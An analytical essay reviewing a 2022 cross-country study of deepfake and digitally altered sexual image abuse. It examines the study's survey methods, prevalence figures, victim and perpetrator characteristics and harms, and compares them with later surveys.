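# The 2022 cross-country study of deepfake and digitally altered imagery abuse by Flynn, Powell, Scott and Cama

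## The study and the survey behind it

*Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022) is an article in the *British Journal of Criminology* about sexual images faked or altered without the consent of the person shown. Its authors are Asher Flynn of Monash University, Anastasia Powell of RMIT University, Adrian J. Scott of Goldsmiths, University of London, and Elena Cama. They examined how common this abuse was in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, who experienced it and who committed it, and discussed its harms and the difficulties it raises for law, policing and prevention. The journal published the article online in 2021, so some works cite it under that year.

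The article came from an Australian Research Council project led by Nicola Henry of RMIT, who co-wrote the project's 2020 summary report but not the article. The project ran from August 2017 to June 2020 and combined interviews with a survey. *Shattering Lives and Myths*, by McGlynn, Rackley and colleagues, describes the UK interviews. In 2018, the researchers spoke to 25 victims and to more than 25 police officers, policy-makers, lawyers and others who deal with such cases. The survey followed in 2019.

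Three other publications report on that survey. Powell, Scott and colleagues published the summary report, *Image-based sexual abuse: An international study of victims and perpetrators*, in 2020. Powell, Scott, Flynn and Sarah McCook followed it in 2022 with two companion papers, *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, on victims, and *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, on perpetrators. All three publications cover both genuine and altered photographs and videos. The article on deepfakes uses the survey's data on altered images.

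### The terms

*Image-based sexual abuse* means taking, creating, sharing or threatening to share a nude or sexual image of someone without their consent. Newspapers tend to call it "revenge porn". Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) rejected that label in *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* because many perpetrators are not seeking revenge and many of the images are not what most people would call pornography. One of their examples is an Australian nurse who photographed an anaesthetised patient's genitals.

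The survey counted three forms of this abuse separately: creating an image, distributing it, and threatening to distribute it. They do not always occur together. A man may secretly film his partner and never show anyone, and a blackmailer may threaten to post a picture that the victim sent willingly. Flynn and colleagues use *poly-victimisation* for one person experiencing more than one form, and *poly-perpetration* for one person committing more than one.

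A *digitally altered sexual image* is a picture or video that someone has changed with any digital tool, from simple photo editing to AI, to make a person appear nude or sexual. The narrower term *sexual deepfake* means a sexual image of a real person that someone has altered or generated with AI. Adding a face to an existing nude photograph counts as creating an image under the definition Henry, Flynn and Powell used in *Image-based sexual abuse: Victims and perpetrators* (March 2019).

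This kind of abuse does not require AI. McGlynn and colleagues quote a woman they call Sarah, who learned from an email that hardcore pornography with her face and real name on it was online. By her account, a man had clearly gone through her Facebook pictures, used photo-editing software to paste her in, and posted the result.

In 2019 that was still the more accessible method. Sexual deepfakes had existed only since 2017, when face-swapped videos appeared on the discussion site Reddit, followed by open-source tools for making them (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*). "Nudify" software, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, was at an early stage. Today anyone can find free and paid nudify apps and use them without any particular skill. Sippy and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *Behind the Deepfake* that the 2019 evidence may be out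 of date.

### Who answered

The researchers hired Qualtrics Panels, a commercial provider, to recruit people aged 16 to 64 from an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The company sent 64,241 invitations, and 6,109 people (9.5%) responded. The researchers set age and gender quotas from census figures to bring the sample closer to the population. They told respondents the survey was about attitudes to and experiences of sex, technology and relationships, including unwanted or harmful behaviour.

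Of the 6,109 respondents, 2,028 lived in the United Kingdom, 2,054 in Australia and 2,027 in New Zealand. (The victimisation paper gives 2,028 for New Zealand too, which must be a slip, since the total would then be 6,110.) Women made up 52.1% and men 47.9%, and the mean age was 39. In the summary report, 6.1% were aged 16 to 19, 23.1% were in their twenties, 25.9% in their thirties, 18.6% in their forties, and 26.3% between 50 and 64.

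Most respondents (88.9%) were heterosexual. The researchers grouped the other 11.1% (679 people), who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual, into a single LGB+ category because the separate groups were too small to analyse reliably. Of all respondents, 73.6% described themselves as White, European or Pākehā (a Māori word for New Zealanders of mainly European descent), and 26.4% as Indigenous, Black, Asian or from another ethnic minority.

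A further 22.2%, or 1,359 people, said they needed help with everyday body movement or communication. Powell and colleagues compare this with census figures for disability of 18% in the UK, 14% in Australia and 18% in New Zealand, and consider that the sample compares favourably. That seems generous, because the sample's figure is higher than all three. The true gap may be wider still, since needing daily help sounds like a stricter test than having a disability. The gap matters because this group reported far more abuse than other respondents, both as victims and as perpetrators.

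Another 53 people identified as transgender (26) or non-binary (27). Powell and colleagues left them out of both companion papers because there were too few for statistical comparison. They are also not included in the total of 6,109, which consists of 3,181 women and 2,928 men.

### What the survey asked

The team adapted the questionnaire from one it had used in Australia in 2016. Respondents read a list of short items, each describing what an image showed, and answered yes or no. The list for victims had ten items. Respondents went through it once for images someone had taken or created of them without consent, again for images someone had distributed, and a third time for images someone had threatened to distribute. This covered 30 possible experiences, and anyone who answered yes to at least one counted as a victim. The list for perpetrators had nine items and worked the same way.

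All of these questions covered the whole period since the respondent turned 16, so the figures measure *lifetime prevalence*, the share of people who report something at any time since a starting age, not only in the past year. That period is four years for a 20-year-old and more than four decades for a 60-year-old, and most of those decades passed before anyone could make a deepfake.

The 2016 list gives an idea of the items. *Image-based sexual abuse among young people*, by Scott, Mainwaring and colleagues, gives its eight entries: images in which the person was partly clothed or semi-nude, had their breasts visible, was completely nude, had their genitals visible, was engaged in a sex act, or was showering, bathing or on the toilet, and images taken up a skirt or down a blouse. None of them mentions alteration. The victims' list had grown to ten by 2019, so the altered-image item was probably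 new that year.

Neither companion paper prints the exact wording of the survey question. In the victimisation paper, Powell and colleagues refer readers to the perpetration paper for more on the items, and there they refer readers to another publication. They define the behaviour as "digitally altering someone's face or body to create a nude or sexual image", and add that this is also known as "deepfakes". That definition does not distinguish a face-swap made by a neural network from a crude cut-and-paste job. RMIT's February 2020 announcement of the results, *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse*, also refers only to "digitally-altered imagery".

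The survey almost certainly did not separate AI from other editing, so its figures for altered images are not figures for deepfakes. Photo editing may well account for most of them, given the tools of the time and the long period the questions covered. A broad question was practical because victims who come across a fake often cannot tell how someone made it. A later survey, which PsyPost describes in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, did count AI-made images separately from other altered ones, and it recorded who was unsure.

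Respondents who reported any abuse also received follow-up questions about one incident. For victims, this was the most significant incident, and the questions covered who did it, what other abuse came with it and what worried them afterwards. For perpetrators, it was the most recent incident.

### Results for all image-based sexual abuse

Overall, 37.7% of respondents (2,306 people) reported at least one experience as a victim, and 17.5% (1,070) said they had done at least one of these things to someone else. The table gives the rates from Powell and colleagues' victimisation and perpetration papers, as percentages of all respondents, of women and of men.

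| Form of abuse | Victims: all | Women | Men | Perpetrators: all | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking or creating | 33.2 | 32.9 | 33.5 | 15.8 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| Distributing | 20.9 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Threatening to distribute | 18.7 | 16.9 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| Any of the three | 37.7 | 38.1 | 37.4 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| All three | 14.1 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 10.8 |

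The 14.1% in the bottom row is the share of people who had experienced all three forms of abuse with any kind of image (862 respondents). The headline rate in the deepfake article is also 14.1%, but it is the share who had experienced any form of abuse with an altered image (864 respondents). In the discussion section of the perpetration paper, Powell and colleagues write that "one in three" respondents had committed abuse, but the rate in their own results is one in six.

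Rates differed little across the three countries. The rate of any victimisation was 39.0% in both the UK and New Zealand and 35.2% in Australia, while perpetration was somewhat higher in New Zealand (19.9%) than in the UK (16.5%) or Australia (16.2%). With samples this large, differences of a few percentage points easily reach statistical significance, and Flynn and colleagues describe the effects as small.

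Women and men were about equally likely to report any victimisation, but women more often said that the perpetrator had also tried to control them (22.1% against 15.0% of men) or made them fear for their safety (11.7% against 4.8%). Most women (76.8%) named a male perpetrator, while 50.3% of men named a woman and 42.9% a man. The men's answers do not fit the authors' remark in their discussion that men were most likely to be victims of other men. These percentages come from follow-up questions that only about 957 of the 2,306 victims answered.

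Powell and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an outcome while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 2 means twice the odds. For victimisation, the largest ratio was 5.03, for people who had ever sent, made or asked for sexual images themselves. The ratio was 2.63 for needing help with movement or communication and 1.61 for being LGB+. For perpetration, it was 2.01 for needing help and 1.59 for being male. LGB+ respondents had reported more perpetration in the raw figures (28.6% against 16.1%), but sexuality no longer predicted perpetration once the researchers controlled for the other factors, including online dating and sexual self-images.

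The overlap between victims and perpetrators is very large. Of the people whose images someone had distributed, 53.0% had themselves committed some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with 8.1% of other respondents. Of the 536 who had threatened to distribute an image, 94.2% had also been victims. Powell and colleagues suggest that some of this may be retaliation, but say their data cannot show whether people were victims or perpetrators first. Some respondents may also have clicked "yes" all the way down the page, which would produce the same pattern.

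### The limits that the authors name

Their main caveat is that the sample is not representative. It was not drawn at random from the population, and they note that online panels may under-represent marginalised groups. They argue that a panel with quotas tends to produce rates close to those from population samples, and cite two earlier studies. But one of these concerns survey experiments, which compare groups within a sample, and a panel can work well for that and still give a poor estimate of how common something is. Quotas for age and gender also don't correct for other ways in which people who join panels and accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. Powell and colleagues call for the study to be repeated with a representative sample.

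Flynn, Powell, Scott and Cama regret that they had too few transgender and non-binary respondents, and too few from particular ethnic and sexual minorities, to analyse these groups separately. They consider comparisons with other surveys difficult because researchers define and measure this abuse in so many ways.

That last caution applies to one of their own findings. In the 2020 summary report, Powell and colleagues wrote that image-based sexual abuse had increased in Australia since 2016, with non-consensual sharing (11% to 19.4% in 2019) and threats (9% to 17.2%) almost doubling. But the 2016 survey used a different panel company, stopped at age 49 and had a shorter list of items. Some of the rise may be real. Including older respondents in 2019 should, if anything, have lowered the rate, since younger people report more of this abuse, but the longer list and the change of panel could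 have raised it.

The survey is also likely to undercount victims, whereas most worries about panels concern overcounting. Victims can report only what they know about, as Henry and colleagues pointed out after the 2016 survey, and many never find out that someone has taken or shared an image of them. Powell and colleagues add that closed forums and dark-web sites seem to trade mainly in images of women and girls, so the similar rates for women and men may partly reflect what each group had been able to discover. The problem is probably worse for altered images, because a perpetrator can make one from a public profile picture without contacting the person in it.

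## What the study found about victims and perpetrators

### How common the abuse was

Of the 6,109 respondents, 864 (14.1%) said they had experienced at least one form of abuse involving an altered image. Creation was the most common form (11.3%), followed by distribution (10.4%) and threats (10.1%). Sippy and colleagues quote these figures in *Behind the Deepfake* and add that men reported higher overall rates than women of both victimization and perpetration.

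Fewer respondents admitted to this abuse than reported experiencing it. Around 8% said they had created, distributed or threatened to distribute an altered sexual image of someone else, according to Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. The difference makes sense, since one person can target several others and people have reasons not to confess even in an anonymous survey.

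Altered images make up a surprisingly large share of the abuse in the survey, given the tools of the time. If the altered-image item was one of the ten on the victims' list, as seems likely, 37% of all victims had experienced this kind of abuse (864 of 2,306). The share is about half among people whose sexual images someone had distributed (10.4% of all respondents against 20.9%) and slightly more than half among people who had received threats (10.1% against 18.7%).

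### More than one form at a time

Flynn and colleagues conclude that this abuse involves poly-victimisation and poly-perpetration. The four published victimisation rates allow a rough estimate of the extent.

At the survey's rates, 1,000 respondents would include 141 victims, who would report 113 cases of creation, 104 of distribution and 101 of threats. That is 318 reports, or about 2.3 forms per victim. If every victim had reported two forms, there would be 282 reports. The other 36 must be reports of a third form, so at least 36 victims, about a quarter of all victims and 3.6% of all respondents, experienced all three.

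At most 88 of the 141 victims can have reported all three forms, because a higher number would leave too few reports for each remaining victim to have one. Even at that limit, 89 victims (63%) would have experienced more than one form. For images of any kind, the average is lower, at 1.9 forms per victim.

Some of this overlap probably comes from how victims find out. If a man pastes a colleague's face onto a nude picture and keeps it on his laptop, she can't report it because she doesn't know about it. She learns about it when he shows it to someone or threatens to, and by then she has experienced two forms of abuse.

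The overall victimization rate is 2.8 percentage points higher than the rate for creation, so about a fifth of victims reported distribution or threats but not creation. This is hard to explain, because a fake has to be created before anyone can distribute it, and nearly everyone who reported distribution should also have reported creation. Some threats are bluffs, and some people may have made the altered image themselves or agreed to it. Other answers may be inconsistent.

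The number of items that people ticked raises a similar doubt. In the perpetration paper, Powell and colleagues report an average of 0.94 "yes" answers per respondent on the ten items about threats. Since only 18.7% of respondents said yes to any of them, those who did must have ticked about five on average. The average among those who said yes to any distribution item is 4.7. These high counts may be accurate, because a single video can fit several descriptions (completely nude, genitals visible, engaged in a sex act), but they could also result from some respondents ticking "yes" without reading the items.

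The project's interviews suggest that at least part of the overlap is real. Most of the UK victims McGlynn and colleagues interviewed had experienced more than one form of image-based sexual abuse, most often all three.

Perpetrators also tended to commit more than one form of abuse. Of the 1,070 people who admitted to any abuse with any kind of image, 479 (45%) had taken or created images, distributed them and made threats.

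### Who reported more of it

Men, younger people, LGB+ people, and people who need help with movement or communication reported more altered-image abuse than other respondents, both as victims and as perpetrators. Racial minorities reported more perpetration but not more victimisation. For image-based abuse in general, by contrast, women and men were about equally likely to report any victimisation.

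The table gives rates for image-based sexual abuse of every kind, taken from Powell and colleagues' two companion papers, to show how large the gaps were. The rates for altered images alone must be lower.

| Group | Victims (%) | Perpetrators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help with movement or communication | 59.3 | 39.6 |
| Does not need help | 31.6 | 11.2 |
| LGB+ | 56.4 | 28.6 |
| Heterosexual | 35.4 | 16.1 |
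| Indigenous, Black, Asian or other ethnic minority | 41.1 | 21.7 |
| White, European or Pākehā | 36.5 | 16.0 |

Victims were 35 years old on average, compared with 41 for other respondents. Perpetrators were 34 on average, compared with 40 for other respondents. Older respondents were reporting on a much longer period, so the difference in risk per year must be larger than these averages suggest.

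The largest and strangest gap in the table is for people who need help. They made up 22% of the sample but 35% of the victims and half of the perpetrators (538 of 1,070). Depending on other people might expose someone to abuse, but it is less clear why it would make them so much more likely to commit it. One possible explanation is careless answering, since a respondent who clicks "yes" to everything might count as a person needing help, a victim and a perpetrator. However, other surveys have found similar patterns. In the victimisation paper, Powell and colleagues cite the 2016 Australian survey, in which 56% of people needing daily assistance had been victims, compared with 18% of others. A 2026 survey that PsyPost describes also found more perpetration of sexual deepfake abuse among people with a disability, as well as among men, younger adults and non-white respondents. A fluke in one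 sample is therefore unlikely, but a problem common to online surveys could still produce all three results.

These are associations in a sample, and none shows that belonging to a group causes anyone to become a victim or a perpetrator. In the companion paper on perpetration, younger people and ethnic minorities had higher raw rates, but Powell and colleagues removed age and ethnicity from their final regression model as non-contributing, as they did with sexuality. Ethnicity had been statistically significant in their initial model, so its removal is a little puzzling. People who date online and exchange sexual pictures have more opportunities for this kind of abuse, so a group that does more of both will tend to report more abuse for that reason alone.

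Perpetrators and victims both tended to agree more than other respondents with statements that play down the harm or excuse the perpetrator, such as the claim that women tend to exaggerate how much the abuse affects them. On a scale from 1 to 7, perpetrators' agreement averaged 3.49, against 2.29 for everyone else. More surprisingly, victims averaged 2.95, against 2.23 for non-victims, and the association remained after controlling for whether the victims had committed abuse themselves. Powell and colleagues suggest that victims may be protecting themselves by minimising what happened.

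Most victims knew the perpetrator. In the same paper, 33.5% named a partner, 27.4% an ex-partner and 15.4% a friend, while 10.8% named a stranger or someone they could not identify. Similarly, 45.3% of perpetrators who had taken or created an image said their most recent victim was a partner. These figures cover every kind of image, and strangers may commit a larger share of altered-image abuse because they need only a public photograph.

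### The interviews and the harms

The project's interviews describe the harms more fully than the survey's yes-or-no questions could. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of 64 articles by Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025), describes a three-year project in the UK, Australia and New Zealand that included interviews with 75 women. This appears to be the same project. The 25 UK victims would be a third of the 75, although some of them were men. Flynn, Cama and colleagues used interviews with 43 professionals for another paper from the project, on attitudes that blame victims and minimise harm.

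It is unclear how many of the 75 had experienced abuse with altered images. Lazard and colleagues note that the interview excerpts on image manipulation discuss Photoshop, not deepfake technology, though they accept that people may use the two terms interchangeably. Sarah's case also involved photo editing. The interviews are therefore evidence about what it is like to appear in a fake image, but contain little about AI.

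In a later commentary, *Whether of politicians, pop stars or teenage girls*, Powell, Scott and two colleagues (2024) wrote that victims reported psychological, social, physical, economic and existential trauma, much like victims of other sexual violence and image-based abuse. Three of the four researchers had co-written the 2022 article.

McGlynn and colleagues give examples of what this can mean, mostly from cases that did not involve altered images. A man they call Stephen, who had been threatened with exposure, could no longer sleep for more than two hours without getting up to check his phone. Louise, who had also been threatened, tried to end her life. Maya said the abuse had changed who she was, which is presumably the kind of harm the researchers call existential.

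McGlynn and colleagues think the usual medical language of trauma is too narrow for the harm this abuse does. They use the term "social rupture" for a break so severe that people divide their lives into before and after, with damage to their relationships, work and sense of self. They also describe "constancy", the feeling that the abuse never ends because the pictures may still be online, where anyone could find them again. Many interviewees had become isolated from friends, family and the internet.

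McGlynn and colleagues argue that the harm from a fake is just as significant as the harm from a real picture, even though the victim knows that the scene never happened, because most viewers cannot tell a good fake from a real picture. One professional they interviewed said, "it's still a picture of you".

More direct evidence came later from *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), which used interviews conducted in June 2024 with 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfake abuse and ten perpetrators. The victims described much the same distress, damage to their reputations and trouble in relationships as victims of other image-based abuse. Because the images were fabricated, they also worried about whether other people would believe they were real, and had the burden of proving that they weren't. The group of victims was small, but their accounts do not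 support the idea that fake images are less harmful than real ones.

### Why the authors still call the abuse gendered

Feminist researchers generally describe image-based sexual abuse as a form of gendered violence. That description is harder to defend if men report at least as much of it as women do. Powell and colleagues address this problem in the companion paper on victimisation, which covers images of all kinds.

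Flynn, Powell, Scott and Cama start from Liz Kelly's 1987 idea of a continuum of sexual violence. Kelly argued that the many kinds of sexual violence have a common character, in that mostly men use them to control women through abuse, coercion and force. She also argued that women's experiences do not fall neatly into violent and non-violent categories. On this view, a threat to post a picture belongs with other kinds of sexual violation, and a woman may experience several kinds, with harms that add up.

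Powell and colleagues then take up a revision by Karen Boyle (2018), who prefers to think of several intersecting continuums, including abuse through technology, sexual violence and abuse by partners. They suggest that image-based abuse is most gendered where these three meet, for example when a controlling ex-partner uses a picture to keep a woman afraid. People who answer yes to the same survey question could therefore have had quite different experiences.

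Their data give this some support. Women were more likely than men to say that the same perpetrator had physically harmed them (10.1% against 6.1%), and they also reported being controlled more and fearing more for their safety. Afterwards, more women had concerns about their emotional wellbeing (90.3% against 77.6%) and their safety (80.4% against 74.1%). Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, likewise found greater harm among women in ten countries, even though women and men experienced the abuse at similar rates.

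But Powell and colleagues call the effect sizes of these differences very small. Women and men were equally likely to have experienced some other abuse from the same person (about 59% of each), though men more often reported further image-based abuse from that person (24.5% against 17.7%). Powell and colleagues suggest that men may have reported less fear and other harm because they see such behaviour as normal among male friends, or because they play down sexual harm, thinking men are supposed to.

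Boyle argues that violence can be gendered because of the ideas about men and women that it expresses, whichever sex experiences it more often. Powell and colleagues apply this to men's higher rate of perpetration, which they think may reflect what men learn to expect of each other. In their perpetration paper, however, they found that women and men who distributed images or threatened to do so were similarly likely to target female and male victims, and equally likely to target partners, ex-partners or friends. They conclude that the relational side of this abuse "is not in and of itself gendered".

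Much of the disagreement is about what "gendered" means. The survey does not support calling this abuse gendered in the sense that women are the main victims. It does support the sense that men commit more of it and, more weakly, that women tend to suffer more from it. Boyle's definition risks being compatible with almost any victimisation rate, so the evidence has to come from motives and consequences.

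That evidence is mostly missing for altered images, because each victim described only one incident in detail and it might have involved a genuine photograph. A man whose friends had pasted his face onto a pornographic picture as a joke and a woman whose ex-partner had done the same to frighten her would count equally towards the 14.1%.

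## Why later surveys give different figures

Flynn and colleagues reported a figure of 14.1% for deepfake and digitally altered imagery abuse. The two large surveys of adults since then found lower figures, with 2.2% of respondents in one and 7% in the other saying they had been victims. These lower figures are surprising because making a convincing fake nude took some skill in 2019 and takes almost none now.

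Most of that drop can't be real, because these are lifetime rates. Anyone who was a victim by 2019 was still one five years later. Even if nobody had become a victim after 2019, the rate in 2024 would still be around 13%. Only about a tenth of the population in the 2019 survey's age range would have been replaced by then, as people turning 65 left it and people turning 16 entered it. The drop must therefore come mainly from differences in the questions, the countries or the people who answered.

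### The two later surveys

The 2.2% figure comes from the ten-country survey that Umbach and colleagues ran in mid-2023 through the polling company YouGov. In an overview of research on deepfake pornography, Döring and Le (2026) cite that figure as the victimisation rate for AI-made sexual images.

The 7% comes from a survey in Australia, the UK and the US. News reports on the survey have given separate figures for perpetrators and victims. In May 2026, PsyPost reported that 3.2% of the survey's 7,231 respondents had created, shared or threatened to share AI-made sexual images of someone, and that 18% had deliberately viewed such images. In November, Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported on a study led by Nicola Henry, in which 7% of more than 7,200 adults in the same three countries had been victims.

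The 3.2% and 7% figures almost certainly come from the same respondents. According to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), Henry's study builds on earlier ones that used the same international dataset. A paper on public attitudes by Henry, Beard and Given (2026), *'It's still abuse'*, also had 7,231 respondents in those countries. The 3.2% are perpetrators and the 7% are victims, so the higher number does not mean that the abuse doubled between May and November. The fieldwork probably took place in 2024, the date on RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. Google funded the project, and its trust and safety researchers took part.

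| | 2019 survey | Ten-country survey | Three-country survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2019 | May–June 2023 | Probably 2024 |
| Countries | UK, Australia, New Zealand | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, US | Australia, UK, US |
| Respondents | 6,109, aged 16–64 | 16,693, aged 18 and over | 7,231 adults |
| Panel | Qualtrics | YouGov | Sago |
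| What counted | Sexual image altered with any tool | Deepfake video | Sexual image made or altered with AI |
| Counted since age | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Victims | 14.1% | 2.2% | 7% |
| Perpetrators | About 8% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

### What counted as a case

The ten-country survey had by far the narrowest definition. It counted only respondents who said that someone had altered a sexual image of them, that the image was a video, and that the video was a deepfake. This left out every still photograph, including anything from a nudify app. It also left out the many victims who didn't know how the video was made, and the researchers accept that they may have undercounted for this reason. Only 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the survey asked many people to identify something they had barely heard of.

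The definition explains only part of the drop, because this survey also found less abuse of other kinds. Umbach and colleagues report that 22.6% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, 40% less than the 37.7% in 2019. If the same reduction applied to altered images, 14.1% would become about 8.5%. Most of the remaining drop, from 8.5% to 2.2%, probably comes from counting only deepfake videos. This calculation is rough, and the reduction varied by kind of abuse. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, found that 14.5% of the same respondents had received a threat to share their intimate images, which is much closer to the 18.7% in 2019.

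The three-country survey is easier to compare with the 2019 one because it began with broad questions. For example, the researchers asked how often respondents had shared a "fake or digitally altered" nude or sexual picture or video of another person without permission, then separated the answers by whether AI was involved. Besides the 3.2% who had used AI, PsyPost reports 1.4% who had altered images without it, 0.5% who were unsure, and 0.3% who had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. Together these make at most 5.4%, which is the figure to compare with about 8% in 2019.

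Including cases without AI and doubtful cases must also raise the figure for victims. If it rose in the same proportion as the figure for perpetrators, 7% would become about 12%. This is only a guess, since victims know less than perpetrators about how an image was made.

The long list of questions in the 2019 survey may help to explain its high overall rate of 37.7%, because a long list reminds people of more incidents than a short one. The number of questions matters less for the figures on altered images, since only one item on the list seems to have concerned them and the three-country survey asked about the same three forms of abuse.

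### Age and country

Both later surveys counted only what happened after respondents turned 18, rather than 16. For a 20-year-old, this halves the period covered, from four years to two. For someone aged 39, the average in the 2019 survey, the period shrinks only from 23 years to 21. The later starting age must lower the rates somewhat, mostly among the youngest respondents, but it can't account for a difference of half. In the three-country survey, the question about sharing also covered only images of people over 18, which excludes a 19-year-old who faked a picture of a 17-year-old. The ten-country sample was also older, with an average age of 46 and no upper limit, and older people report less of this abuse.

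The choice of countries affects the figures more than is apparent from the headlines. In the ten-country survey, victimisation ranged from 0.7% in Belgium to 3.7% in Australia. Australia is the only country in all three surveys, so its 3.7% is a fairer comparison with 2019 than the overall 2.2%.

In the three-country survey, perpetration was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. There were about 2,400 respondents in each country, so the plain average is 4.1%, not the published 3.2%. Weighting the countries by adult population does give 3.2%, and this is presumably what the researchers did. It means that the US, which was not in the 2019 survey and had the lowest rate of the three, carries more than three quarters of the weight in the headline figure. The average for the UK and Australia alone is 4.8%. Adding the 2.2 percentage points for images without AI, unsure answers and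 bluffs brings it to about 7%, which is close to the 2019 rate. (Those 2.2 points are for all three countries together, so they may be slightly wrong for these two.)

Little of the gap in perpetration rates remains unexplained, but more of the gap in victimisation rates does. Australia had the highest victimisation rate of the three countries, at 7.7%, so leaving out the US cannot raise the overall figure much. Even with a generous allowance for images altered without AI, Australia's rate reaches about 13%. That is slightly below the 2022 study's 14.1%, although several more years of increasingly easy tools should have pushed the later figure above it.

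### Careless and false answers

The 2019 survey also gives high figures for genuine images. In their review of earlier research, Umbach and colleagues list rates from 10.7% to 33.2% for taking intimate images without consent and from 6.8% to 18.7% for threats, and the highest rate in each range comes from the 2019 survey. Its long list of items may be one reason for the high figures. Another may be that some people in its opt-in panel falsely answered "yes" because they were rushing to get paid or thought it was funny.

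False "yes" answers inflate estimates of rare events proportionally far more than estimates of common ones. Suppose 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, and 30 of the 1,000 tick "yes" to everything without reading. Those 30 all count as victims, along with about 19 of the other 970, so the survey's estimate is 4.9%, more than double the real rate. If the real rate were 35%, the same 30 people would raise the estimate only to 37%.

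Mistakes in the other direction do not cancel this out. If 30 people ticked "no" to everything instead, a true rate of 2% would fall only to 1.94%, because hardly any of them would have been victims.

Respondents who answer at random inflate the share of people counted as victims almost as much as those who always answer "yes". Someone who answers three yes-or-no questions at random, one each on creation, distribution and threats, has a seven in eight chance of saying "yes" at least once and being counted as a victim.

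If the true rate were 7%, nearly 8% of respondents would have to be wrongly counted as victims to produce the 2019 figure of 14.1%. If the true rate were 12%, between 2% and 3% would be enough. An error of 2% to 3% is easy to believe of an online panel, but one of nearly 8% is harder to believe.

Researchers can screen for some of this. In the ten-country survey, YouGov checked for bots and for people who answered too fast. In *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, also drawn from an online panel. They checked for duplicates, speed, attention and "straight-lining" (giving the same answer all the way down a page), and removed only 16 people, fewer than 1%. This is mildly reassuring about panels, but such checks cannot catch someone who reads every question and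 lies.

The odd overlap between victims and perpetrators also remained after screening. The New Daily (2024) reported that most people in the ten-country survey who admitted to sextortion (threatening to share someone's intimate images) said they had also been victims of it. The equivalent overlap in 2019 was 94.2%. Either the overlap is largely real or both surveys contain errors that standard checks miss.

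Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2019 data for false answers. Anyone with access to the responses could start by counting and removing people who ticked "yes" to all 30 items or finished implausibly fast, then recalculating the 14.1% figure. For now, careless answering is a plausible but untested explanation for part of the gap.

### Why men report more of it

Men reported more altered-image abuse than women in 2019, and the later surveys found the same pattern. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had created deepfake pornography of them. The rates for threats were 1.6% and 0.8%. The difference was larger in the three-country survey, where 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported some form of AI-generated abuse.

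Women nevertheless reported more fear for their safety and more harm to their mental and physical health, according to Xinhua, although almost 87% of all victims in the three-country survey reported at least one effect on their lives. Döring and Le attribute this difference to a sexual double standard. They argue that a fabricated sexual image exposes a woman to shaming and ostracism that have no equivalent for men. "No equivalent" seems too strong, given what threats of exposure have done to some men, but a double standard could explain why similar images do more damage to women.

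Other kinds of evidence suggest that the victims are mostly women. Women appear in nearly all the pornographic deepfake videos counted online, and many of them are actors and musicians. Döring and Le also note that most people who post on social media as victims of deepfake pornography or bystanders to it are women, while most who post as perpetrators are men.

The video counts and the surveys can both be right because they measure different things. A film star who appears in 2,000 fake videos adds 2,000 to a count of videos but would add only one person to a survey, and she is unlikely to be on a survey panel. An office worker whose friends pass round a single fake picture of him adds one person to the survey and nothing to the video count, because the picture never reaches a public website. People who suffered more may be more likely to write about it on social media, which would bias a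 sample of posts.

Sextortion probably explains some of the men's higher rates. The New Daily reports that men were more likely than women to have been victims of it in the ten-country survey, and that almost 16% of Australian adults had been threatened in this way. Policing Insight describes a campaign aimed mainly at men by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. The campaign used AI-generated videos of attractive women trying to lure men into financial scams. A blackmailer who fakes a picture of a man needs to create it and threaten him with it, but doesn't need to share it. This fits the ten-country results, in which men reported more creation and more threats, while the difference for sharing (1.5% of men and 1.0% of women) was small enough to be chance. However, the survey found too few victims to reliably show that sharing follows a different pattern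 from creation and threats.

Women may also be less likely than men to find out about fake images of themselves. Men in the three-country survey were far more likely than women to have deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes (29% against 8%). A survey of victims can't count images the victims don't know about, but a survey of perpetrators can count some of them. PsyPost reports that people who had shared sexual deepfakes more often said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%). If hidden sharing of women's images were the main explanation, we would expect the opposite. But the survey included only around 300 perpetrators of any kind, and the sharing figures don't cover images that their makers never showed to anyone.

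Women may also find the image but not recognise it as a deepfake. Men in the ten-country survey were nearly twice as likely as women to say they were quite familiar with deepfake pornography, and the survey counted a video only if the victim recognised it as a deepfake. This can't explain the 2019 result, because that survey included images altered with any tool.

Response error could also create a gap between men and women where none exists. Suppose that 3% of men and 3% of women are victims, and that 7% of the other men and 1% of the other women falsely say "yes". The survey would report 9.8% for men and 4.0% for women, very close to the 10.2% and 3.8% in the three-country survey. But 7% is a high rate of false answers, and there is no published evidence that men on this panel were so much less reliable than women. The other surveys also provide some evidence against this explanation, because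 women and men reported image-based abuse overall at about the same rate in both 2019 and 2023. If false answers by men were common, men's overall rates should have been higher than women's, unless women's true rates were higher by about the same amount.

I think some of the difference is real, since both victims and perpetrators report many male targets, but its size is very uncertain.

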